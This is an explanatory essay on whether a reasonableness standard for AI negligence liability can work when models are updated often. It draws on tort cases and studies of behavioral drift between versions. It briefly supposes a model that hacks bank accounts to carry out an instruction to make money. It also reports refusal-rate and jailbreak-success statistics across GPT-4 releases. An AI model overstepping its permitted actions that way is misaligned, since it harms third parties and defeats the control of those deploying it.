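# Can a Reasonable AI Behavior Standard Survive Frequent Model Updates?

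## What is a reasonableness standard, and how could it apply to AI?

The reasonable-person standard is the legal test that compares a defendant's conduct with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same circumstances. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries use it mainly in negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Several legal scholars have proposed a similar standard for artificial intelligence. A reasonable-system standard is any test that judges an AI system's behavior against a benchmark of reasonable behavior, called the comparator, to decide whether a person or company is liable. The comparator may be a person, a system or a group.

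A reasonableness test is easier to apply to people in one respect, because the driver who testifies at trial is recognizably the driver who had the crash. A company may have replaced its AI model, retrained it or given it new instructions many times between an accident and a trial, so it is an open question whether a reasonable-system standard can work at all.

### The elements of negligence

If a café owner mops a tiled floor during the lunch rush and leaves it unattended without a sign, a customer might slip and break her wrist. To win damages, she must prove duty, breach, causation and harm, showing that each is more likely than not.

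The owner's duty to take reasonable care for the safety of people who come in is rarely disputed. Breach means falling short of that care, and a careful owner would have put out a sign or waited for the room to empty. To prove causation, the customer must show that she would not have fallen but for the wet, unmarked floor, and that her injury is not too remote from the carelessness. She must also have suffered actual harm. If she had skidded, grabbed a table and stayed upright, the owner would have been just as careless but would owe her nothing.

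Remoteness depends largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable actor would have anticipated the type of harm that occurred. The actor need not have foreseen the particular victim or injury. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains liable even if nobody could have predicted the specific harm, so long as its general nature was foreseeable. Choi thinks the developer has a better argument when a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently. It is hard to say how consistently courts would follow this. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and observe that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make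 the defendant pay.

### An objective test, with allowances

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), English judges refused to make breach depend on whether the defendant had honestly done his best. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land, close to cottages that Vaughan owned. Over several weeks, people warned him that the stack might catch fire. He said he would chance it, though he did cut a sort of chimney through the hay. The stack ignited by itself and the fire destroyed the cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he could not help lacking the highest intelligence. The court rejected this argument, holding that individual judgment is "as variable as the length of the foot" and that a test based on it would be no rule at all.

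Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the reasoning its best-known form in Lecture III of *The Common Law* (1881). Holmes wrote that heaven may make allowances for a man who was born hasty and awkward, but that his accidents hurt other people just as much as if they came from "guilty neglect". His neighbors are therefore entitled to the care of an average prudent man, even if he cannot meet that standard. Such an external test is attractive for AI because a court can apply it without settling what, if anything, goes on inside the system.

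An objective standard can require different things of different people. Courts consider the circumstances, so a driver who swerves in a sudden emergency does not have to choose as well as someone with time to think. Courts also allow for obvious physical limits. In Holmes's example, a blind person does not have to take precautions that require sight, but must take those that a blind person can.

The law holds people with special skills to a higher standard. A surgeon has to operate as a competent surgeon would. In England, under *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the same practice. That test still applies when clinicians use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Inexperience doesn't lower the standard, so a newly licensed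 teenager has to drive as carefully as anyone else. Choi applies both ideas to the people who build AI. An unpaid hobbyist who builds models would have to know what a reasonably prudent modeler knows, while a court might compare someone who only cleans training data with a high school or college graduate.

Courts hold children to a lower standard of care than adults, comparing a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. They apply the adult standard when a child takes up a dangerous adult activity, such as driving a fast machine, because the people nearby face the same danger whoever is driving. In *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1979), the Supreme Court of Washington held a thirteen-year-old snowmobile driver to the adult standard.

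### How much care is enough?

Judge Learned Hand made the most famous attempt to define "reasonable" in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbor, hit a tanker and sunk. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

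Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that handles two million conversations a year. One conversation in 100,000 ends with a customer following dangerous dosage advice, at an average cost of $50,000. That makes 20 incidents and an expected loss of $1 million a year. A filter that would stop three quarters of them costs $200,000 a year. Since it prevents $750,000 of expected harm, a careful company would install it. Hiring pharmacists to reread every answer might stop the remaining five incidents, worth $250,000, but at a cost of $3 million, and the formula does not require that. (The comparison is always between a precaution and the harm that this precaution would prevent.)

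Hand himself conceded two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, that his quantities can hardly ever be measured, and juries mostly weigh them by feel. AI may be an exception for P, the probability of harm, because a developer can ask a model the same ten thousand questions before release and count the bad answers, though the count applies only to the version tested.

A company can be liable even if it does what its competitors do, as Hand had already held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up storm warnings in time to seek shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, but Hand still held these owners liable because a whole industry may lag behind, and there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse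 their omission".

Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive, and it tends to count more heavily against a defendant than for one. Courts treat failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. Following them helps, but according to Choi it is no defense if the entire industry has fallen behind. A reasonable developer also does not have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. Choi does see a case for judging AI developers by professional custom, more like doctors, on the ground that practices are changing too fast for a single standard. That would give up much of what *The T.J. Hooper* achieved, though Choi adds that courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

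### Judging the developer or judging the output

When an AI system causes damage, a court could apply a reasonableness standard to the conduct of the people responsible, who are the developer that trains the model and the deployer that builds it into a product or service. The court could instead apply the standard to the system's output, judging it as if it were conduct.

van der Merwe and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. A user tells a general-purpose model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither user nor developer intended or predicted. Under ordinary negligence the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions before or after release. That means arguing about test plans, safeguards and what the engineers knew. If the court judges the output instead, most of this drops away. No reasonable comparator would have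 robbed a bank to carry out an innocent instruction, so the behavior falls short and the company pays, however careful its engineers were.

Choi argues for keeping the focus on builders, because talking about the properties of systems lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they impose on others. The opposing argument is mostly that it is hard to establish whether developers took reasonable care in programming a system when its way of working may have developed through processes they cannot see into. Judging the system's output avoids that difficulty, but a careful developer can then be held liable, which moves the rule some way toward strict liability (liability without fault). The court also needs something to compare the system with, and scholars have proposed everything from a human professional to other AI models.

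Whichever way a court rules, a person or a company pays, because AI has no legal personality and nobody can sue a model or collect damages from it. For the same reason, English law does not make a company vicariously liable for an AI agent as it would for an employee. Vicarious liability makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs even when the employers were not at fault. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it requires a wrong by another legal person, and a model is not one. A court that wanted to hold a company liable for its system's "carelessness" would need some other rule.

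Some legal decisions already come close to applying a reasonableness standard to AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which it regarded as an expression of Google's own business activities. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court also rejected the defense that users can check the summaries for themselves. The Canadian tribunal still considered whether the company had taken care, while the German court, at least as Schneier describes its reasoning, held the company directly responsible for the output.

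### Where the law stands

Few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so the best guides are two expert projects, neither of which binds a judge. One comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice. It consulted on a draft statement about AI harms until 13 February 2026 and published the final text on 7 July (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). English courts have followed the Taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, so judges will probably give this statement some weight.

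The taskforce concluded that existing English law can handle AI. Contracts will allocate most of the liability among the businesses involved, and negligence law will cover most of the rest. The developer of a narrow application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, is fairly exposed to liability. The developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build) is unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, developers are also more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input.

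All of this is about the conduct of people and companies. Commenting on the draft, the law firm HSF Kramer noted that the inquiry would cover whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model and whether using AI at all was reasonable.

The taskforce suggested that a developer who has pushed out software updates to deal with risks of harm may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* finds this somewhat surprising, since it seems to punish developers for fixing things. The firm expects the incentive not to update to be offset, because a developer who withholds a needed fix makes an injury more likely and may breach whatever duty a court later finds. That seems right, but it still means a court can examine a developer's updates as part of its conduct.

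The American Law Institute, a US body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose legal summaries courts often follow, approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. The project aims to produce a set of principles grounded in existing tort doctrine, according to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the institute chose "Principles" over one of its usual Restatements because there was too little case law to restate, and that it confined the work to bodily injury and property damage. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Mark Geistfeld, one of the two law professors drafting the text, said that AI differs from the usual subject of product liability because AI systems evolve and behave probabilistically. The project is still at the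 stage of preliminary drafts. Members voted on drafts from several other projects in May 2026 but on none from this one, going by the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026).

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for the conduct of their systems, rather than waiting for gradual adaptation.

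### What can change in an AI product

A chatbot or agent is made of several parts that different people can change at different times, although "the system" in a reasonable-system standard sounds like one thing.

| Part | What it is | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, often many billions, that training produces and that turn an input into an output | Developer |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which alters the weights | Developer, deployer or a third party |
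| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's message | Developer or deployer |
| Sampling settings | Controls on how much chance enters the choice of each next word | Developer or deployer |
| Reasoning effort | How much working-out the model does before it answers | Deployer, user or an automatic setting |
| Tools | Search engines, databases, payment accounts and other programs the model can operate | Deployer, user or the tool's owner |
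| Serving software | The programs that run the model on its chips, often with rounded weights to save memory | Developer or hosting company |

A language model samples its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the conversion. If the only two possible tokens are "refuse" and "comply", and "refuse" scores two points higher, the model picks "refuse" about 88% of the time at temperature 1, about 98% at 0.5, and about 73% at 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights. Even when the weights and temperature both stay the same, the same question can get different answers on different tries, so one bad answer is weak evidence of a model's disposition,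 its tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations.

A version is one released state of a model, identified by its weights. Fine-tuning therefore creates a new version, while changing the system prompt or adding a tool keeps the same version but may still change what the product does. An alias is a model name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. A deployer whose software calls "assistant-latest" may get different weights from one day to the next without changing its own code. If the software requests a fixed version instead, the weights should stay the same until the provider withdraws that version. A court that knows only the alias and the date of an accident still has to find out which version the alias pointed to that day, and which prompt, settings and tools were in use.

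## Why might frequent updates undermine the standard?

Jurors deciding how a reasonable driver would have behaved can draw on a lifetime around cars. Nobody had that experience when cars were new, and courts and the public built it up gradually as they dealt with accidents. The argument from instability is that AI systems change too quickly, and differ too much from one another, for anyone to build up similar experience with them. A court applying the standard would then have little idea what "reasonable" required.

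### How courts get used to a new technology

*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) describes how negligence law usually adapts to a new technology. At first, the technology injures people in ways nobody has intuitions about, even if it injures fewer people than before. Over time, people notice which failures keep happening, and accidents that once looked like freak events become ones a careful person would guard against. Companies turn these lessons into best practices, which courts can treat as evidence of reasonable care. With AI, the hope is that people will learn which kinds of cases a tool tends to get wrong, so that a court could fault someone for trusting it in those cases.

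Selbst gives three reasons why this may not happen, which he calls opacity, context-dependence and speed. Companies treat what they know about their products' errors as trade secrets, and an expert witness from one company won't know how another built its model. The public therefore hears about too few specific failures to form a view about which are blameworthy. Even with full access, there might be no pattern. A traditional machine is stable once it leaves the factory, but AI "is shipped incomplete" and changes with new data, so tools that two hospitals have trained on their own patients' data may fail in different ways. And because AI develops faster than tort law, the technology may have changed before courts decide what was reasonable for an earlier version. Secrecy adds to the delay, since leaks and public accidents may reveal a failure only after the product has changed.

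Parts of Selbst's argument are dated, because he was writing about doctors, financial advisers and other people who use AI to help them decide, before chatbots were in general use. Anyone can now probe a chatbot by asking it questions, and many companies build on the same few models, so errors are more likely to form a pattern than if every hospital had built its own tool. But those companies add their own prompts and fine-tuning, and developers keep replacing the underlying models, which has probably made the problem of speed worse.

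Courts can learn what "reasonable" means from past failures only if the next case resembles them, and frequent updates reduce that resemblance. How much this matters depends on what people need experience with past failures for.

### What has to stay the same, and for how long

Suppose a pharmacy chain updates its chatbot every month. The March version tells a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, that she can safely take ibuprofen for her back. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and she ends up in the hospital. She sues, and by the time the trial starts three years later, the chatbot has been updated 36 times.

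Such delays are realistic. In *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, Carroll (2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder is suing OpenAI in San Francisco over a chatbot that he says encouraged his manic thinking. The story is tagged GPT-4o, the name of a model OpenAI released in May 2024. If that is the model at issue, it was two years old when the story appeared in July 2026.

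In the pharmacy case, stable behavior might matter for foreseeing the harm, justifying a user's trust, forming an industry custom, and giving later courts a useful precedent.

**Foreseeing harm** needs the least stability between versions. Courts look at what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, so the 36 later versions are irrelevant. Only the type of harm has to stay the same, and only from the company's last tests until the accident. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Similarly, the pharmacy chain can expect any version of its chatbot to occasionally give bad advice about medicines.

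Some failures may be inherent in the technology. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which discusses lawyers who filed AI-generated falsehoods in court, argues that fabrication can be a calculable consequence of a model's architecture and its input. That would make fabrication a foreseeable engineering risk, presumably also in any later version with the same architecture.

The likelihood of harm, which Hand's formula also requires, is less stable than the type of harm, but the company can remeasure it for each version. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects a "reasonable AI developer" to understand how its models fail and to act on the knowledge its own systems generate.

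The two sides in a lawsuit will fight over how broadly to describe the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the shooter planned. A developer could make a similar argument about an update, that nobody could have known the March version would stop recognizing warfarin. That argument would probably fail if the court described the harm more broadly, as "dangerous advice about medicines".

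**Justified reliance** needs much more stability, because users learn what to trust from experience. A pharmacist at the chain might check the chatbot's answers about blood thinners for a year, find no mistakes, and stop checking in February. Her confidence would be based on answers from a dozen versions that the chain no longer runs.

Whether the pharmacist was careless depends largely on what she could tell about the change. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) discusses a similar problem with software that detects tumors. The software was trained on evenly lit images, but a doctor gives it one taken with a bright light in the room, and it misses a cancer. If the software accepts any image without a warning, the doctor has no reason to suspect that lighting matters, and a court may well find that she acted reasonably. If the instructions call for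 evenly lit images, the lighting is her responsibility. Similarly, if a chatbot's screen looks the same before and after an update, the pharmacist has no reason to start checking its answers again. However, a court might expect a professional to know that the product changes every month, though it would be harsh to expect this of a customer.

Updates that make a system safer overall can still disrupt how people rely on it. Selbst imagines a hospital that misdiagnoses ten percent of cancer screenings without AI and five percent with it. Because machines make different errors from people, the five percent would mostly be patients whom the doctors would have diagnosed correctly. Similarly, a new version of a chatbot could make fewer mistakes than the old one, but in new places where experienced users have stopped checking.

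An industry custom can form around AI behavior that keeps changing, as long as the practice itself stays useful. The radios in *The T.J. Hooper* did the same job every year. Asking each new release the same thousand questions about drug combinations would also be as sensible three years later as it was in March. Other customs would quickly become outdated. A line in the system prompt that stops the March version from recommending ibuprofen might have no effect on the version in use by summer, and a court could hardly blame a company for leaving it out.

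Selbst doubts that general best practices will be enough. They don't show which errors are most likely in medicine or finance. Unless companies disclose what happened when someone skipped a practice, outsiders can't tell which omissions matter. The woman who took ibuprofen might prove that the chain skipped a customary test but still be unable to show that the test would have caught the mistake.

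Precedents require the AI to stay stable the longest. If another customer were hurt a year after the trial, a court would have to apply a ruling about the March version to a version released 48 updates later.

Detailed precedents about careful behavior are hard to apply to new cases even when technology doesn't change, so model updates matter less here than one might think. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes tried to settle the matter for railroad crossings by requiring drivers to stop and get out to look if they could not otherwise be sure that no train was dangerously near. Seven years later, when trains had barely changed, the Supreme Court limited the rule in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* because getting out is often useless and sometimes dangerous. By the time the driver is back in his seat, a train that was out of sight may have reached the crossing.

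Rulings about whether a duty exists, or about a specific precaution, last longer than rulings about a particular version. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" under which courts would ask whether the developer had built in identifiable features, such as a gate that stops an AI agent before an irreversible step, and would not have to assess whether the agent's outputs were reasonable. A ruling that the pharmacy's chatbot needed an automatic check against a list of dangerous drug combinations could still be useful 48 versions later, while a ruling that the company had tested the March version thoroughly enough would be much less useful by then.

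### A fixed standard for a changing system

An obvious reply is that the reasonable-person standard was always external, so it can stay fixed while AI systems change. Holmes held that a hasty and awkward man must meet the same standard as everyone else, and so would a hasty and awkward version of a chatbot.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) defends general legal standards on similar grounds. The law treats robbery the same whether the robber uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun, because the wrong is frightening people and taking their property. Rules about particular technologies become outdated sooner. When elevators were new, many US states barred anyone under eighteen from operating one that traveled faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles per hour. A standard such as reasonable care leaves the details to a later court, which can look at the facts as they turned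 out.

Courts could largely solve the problem of precedent by judging outputs. Telling a warfarin patient to take ibuprofen is bad advice whichever version of the model gives it, so a court that has ruled against that answer once can do so again without knowing anything about the model's weights. Foreseeability would also matter less, because the court would no longer be asking mainly what the engineers should have expected.

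But Selbst worried that courts would not learn how to apply the standard, not that the standard itself would change. The warfarin case is easy because medicine supplies the answer. No comparable body of knowledge settles how firmly a chatbot should contradict a user who is becoming delusional, or how many times an agent should retry a failed payment. Courts would have to learn this from experience with AI.

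A fixed standard also gives users and developers little guidance if they learn what it means only after a trial. Dickinson acknowledges that standards cost more to apply than rules, and mentions Montana's experiment with a reasonableness standard for speeding between 1995 and 1998. The state's supreme court ended the experiment by holding that the law was too vague for drivers to know what it required. Negligence law doesn't have to be as precise as a law that punishes people, but a pharmacist deciding whether to trust this month's version of a model has much the same difficulty as those drivers. Users therefore still have trouble knowing when to rely on a model, and companies cannot easily establish customs of good practice without knowing what courts expect of them.

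In other cases, nobody can trace the fault. Dickinson describes a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, perhaps because of its code, its training data or an interaction between several subsystems. He suggests courts could leave the loss with a victim who can't prove a wrong, or impose strict liability. Both approaches are workable, but a finding about reasonable care wouldn't decide who pays under either.

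### Comparisons with people and with medicine

People are inconsistent too. A careful driver may run a stop sign after a bad night's sleep, and the court judges what she did that morning without asking whether she would do it again. Negligence law has always allowed for the limits of human minds. Selbst describes foreseeability as the law's way of compensating for those limits, because nobody can gather and process everything relevant to a decision. If courts can judge people who vary from day to day, they don't need to require perfect stability from an AI system.

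This answer works well for foreseeability and precedent, since both concern types of conduct more than the character of the actor. It is less convincing about reliance. Tiredness, haste and distraction are old human failings that jurors know from their own experience. Human lapses also tend to be scattered. A pharmacist's bad week puts the customers at her counter at risk, while a bad release affects every branch at once. That is a reason to demand more care before an update, because the expected harm in Hand's formula grows with the number of people exposed.

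Medicine is a closer comparison because the standard itself changes. US tort law accepts that new technology alters what is possible and may therefore change a profession's standard of care, according to Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, whom Selbst quotes. By a 2009 count that Selbst and colleagues cite, almost half of US states had also changed how they set the standard for doctors, replacing customary practice with an objective test of reasonable care.

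Courts deal with changing standards by applying the one that held at the time of the accident. In the English case *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954), two men had been paralyzed by spinal anesthetics during operations in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The men lost because doctors did not know about the danger in 1947, although they did by the time of the appeal. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." A court could likewise judge the pharmacy chain by what careful companies were doing in the month of the accident. Courts can still use both custom and foreseeability when practices change rapidly, as long as they assess them as of the right date.

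The comparison fails in one important respect, because a chatbot can change while people are learning about it. Medical knowledge changed between 1947 and 1954, but glass, phenol and the human spine did not, so what doctors learned from the accident protected later patients. If a pharmacist discovers that the March version of a chatbot overlooks blood thinners, that may no longer be true of the April version.

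One way to avoid this problem is to base the standard on the stakes of a decision, which change much more slowly than software. Selbst reports a proposal by Nicholson Price for doctors who follow AI recommendations. Doctors could follow low-risk suggestions, such as an extra test, without specially checking the AI. Riskier suggestions, such as powerful drugs, would need some validation of the process behind them, and some, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman, would never be acceptable. Doctors could apply these rules to any version of the AI, although the validation would have to keep up with the updates.

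### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu argues that unpredictability results from developers' choices. Developers choose architectures with billions of interacting parameters because they perform better than simpler models that people could inspect. They also choose to give a system a goal without specifying each step toward it. Since they accepted unpredictability in exchange for performance, they should not be able to use it to escape liability.

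Some would reply that nobody chooses unpredictability, because it comes from emergent behavior in large models and the limits of what designers can know. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, since developers still decide to ignore known risks. The fact that the whole industry builds models the same way is also a weak defense after *The T.J. Hooper*. The argument is weaker in its list of alternatives, which includes decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks. None of these could do the work of a modern chatbot, so for many products the choice is between an unpredictable system and no system.

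The argument is stronger for updates, though Abungu doesn't say so. A company decides how often to release a new version, how long to test it, whether to tell users, and whether to keep the old one available. If the March version behaves unexpectedly because the chain rushed it out, the chain can hardly call the surprise unavoidable. But some updates fix dangerous faults, and delaying those could be careless too.

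Abungu wants US courts to change how they decide whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care. At this stage, Oregon courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable, while New York courts look closely at the facts. Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular failure, and might win before a jury heard the case. Under Abungu's proposal, it would be enough to establish a duty that the death was a personal injury resulting from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent.

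That category isn't specific to any version, so a ruling based on it would carry over to later versions. However, the proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, and only for agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision. The pharmacy's chatbot would probably qualify if it ordered the ibuprofen by itself, but not if it only answered a question.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, two tort scholars whom Abungu discusses, object that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, because people can't take precautions against harm they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that developers could take general precautions, such as using more transparent models, and that foreseeability would still matter when the jury considers breach and causation. The woman's lawyers would therefore still have to show what a careful company would have done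 before releasing the March version. The proposal would not give them an industry custom to point to or settle whether the pharmacist was right to stop checking.

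## How much does behavior change between versions?

The argument from instability assumes that the pharmacy's April chatbot may behave quite differently from its March one. Researchers can check this by giving two versions the same questions and comparing the answers. Drift is a change in measured behavior, over time or between versions, that is larger than the variation seen when the model hasn't changed.

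### Two releases of GPT-4

The best-known comparison, now more than three years old, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It tested the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on tasks ranging from medical exam questions to computer code. In the result that made headlines, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

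All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime", the June version almost always guessed "composite", and neither checked for divisors. They argue that GPT-4's answering habit had changed but that it had not lost an ability. Abilities come from a long and expensive initial training, while the fine-tuning that shapes a chatbot's behavior is cheap and happens regularly.

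Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version classified 98.7% of all the numbers as composite, much as the critics had found. The March version looks better than guessing on this test, but much of its apparent skill may have been spotting even numbers and numbers that end in 5. The new composites were a random sample from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, had left out every number with a factor below 30.

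A wrong answer does the same damage whether a model's habits or its abilities have changed, so the difference matters less to an injured customer than to an engineer. If anything, a changed habit is worse for the defendant, because a company can often correct it with a different prompt, which makes the burden of precautions in Hand's formula small.

Other results bear more directly on liability. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8% (a difference of only six questions, so perhaps partly luck). They also tried a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its success rate fell from 78% to 31% on GPT-4, but only from 100% to 96% on GPT-3.5. A deployer who had heard that the June update was safer would have been right about GPT-4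 but not about GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 also became much less likely to give opinions. In March it answered 97.6% of the questions in a set of public opinion polls, and in June it answered 22.1%. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its answers changed. When the researchers ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed, so chance explains at most a small part of the change.

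Two further results show how poorly an overall score can describe an update. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. In programming, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of its programs worked, compared with 52% in March. The code had improved, but the new formatting broke software that relied on the old format.

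### Twelve versions of four open models

A comparison of two releases could have caught an unusual update. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more updates, using open models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. It compares three successive generations of each of four model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), for a total of 12 versions and eight updates between generations. Every version answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three phrasings of the prompt.

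Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.00 percentage points between adjacent generations. To see how much of this could be noise, Fan and colleagues simulated the experiment 5,000 times, assuming that all three generations in a line had the same underlying rate of correct answers. In these simulations, scores differed by 2.22 points on average, and that average exceeded 3.30 points in only about one simulation in a thousand. The real changes were about 3.6 times as large as noise would produce. Fan and colleagues present this as a rough comparison, not a formal significance test, because the simulation treats answers as independent even though the same questions are repeated.

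Four model lines with two updates each, scored on five benchmarks, gave 40 changes, of which 19 (47.5%) were for the worse. Predicting that each new generation would score better than the last would have been little more accurate than a coin toss. The averages below are calculated from the scores that Fan and colleagues list for each version.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average size of change (points) | Average net change (points) | Changes for the worse |
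|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 8.1 | −3.1 | 5 of 8 |
| BBQ | Answering questions without relying on stereotypes | 14.6 | +8.7 | 2 of 8 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 4.5 | +0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| ToxiGen | Telling toxic statements from harmless ones | 6.4 | +2.7 | 3 of 8 |
| XSTest | Refusing unsafe requests but not harmless ones | 6.5 | +2.8 | 4 of 8 |

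The net fall in truthfulness comes from one release. Qwen's third generation scored 26.6 points lower on TruthfulQA than its second, while the other seven changes average roughly zero. On BBQ, Gemma rose from 30.3% to 65.0% in one step. Because BBQ offers three possible answers, guessing would have scored about 33%, so the older Gemma may have been unable to do the test rather than prejudiced. Scores on a fairness benchmark can change because a model has become more capable, even if its disposition has stayed the same.

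The amount of change also varies widely between model lines. Qwen's scores moved by 11.3 points on average and Mistral's by 3.7. Mistral's three truthfulness scores were 50.8%, 51.2% and 50.0%. Changes in model size explain little of the drift. In the five of eight steps where the number of parameters stayed the same, scores still changed by 7.68 points on average.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to the chatbots most people use. The largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and all the models ran with heavily rounded weights. The study included no closed models, which companies run on their own computers and don't release. Fan and colleagues also altered four of the five benchmarks to suit chat models and used one fixed sample of 200 questions, so they can't tell how much a different sample would have changed the results.

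For a court, the biggest limitation may be that a new generation is not a typical update. Most of the steps took three to nine months and combined new training data with new methods. One compared a Yi model with a larger sibling released at the same time, so it wasn't an update in the ordinary sense. The pharmacy's monthly releases might change its chatbot much less. Fan and colleagues draw the suitably narrow conclusion that a trust score applies only to the version tested, and that anyone relying on the score should measure again after each materially new release.

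### Political and moral answers

Much of the longer-term evidence on closed models concerns politics. *Changing Tunes* (2026) followed leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. Each week the researchers asked them the same 200 questions on 12 political topics, derived from real changes in regulation. The models stayed mostly neutral. Their answers drifted along the left-right spectrum, increasingly toward the right, but the shifts were small and varied by topic and model. The models also hedged more over time.

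The shifts often coincided with new releases, which suggests that developers' updates caused at least some of them. Other shifts may have happened between releases, while the model's name stayed the same.

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in a similar direction over a longer period. The study collected 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using dated model names so that each test applied to one known version. The newer models leaned less to the left, but their personality tests still produced progressive profiles. A model's stated positions can evidently shift while related tendencies persist through several complete replacements of the weights.

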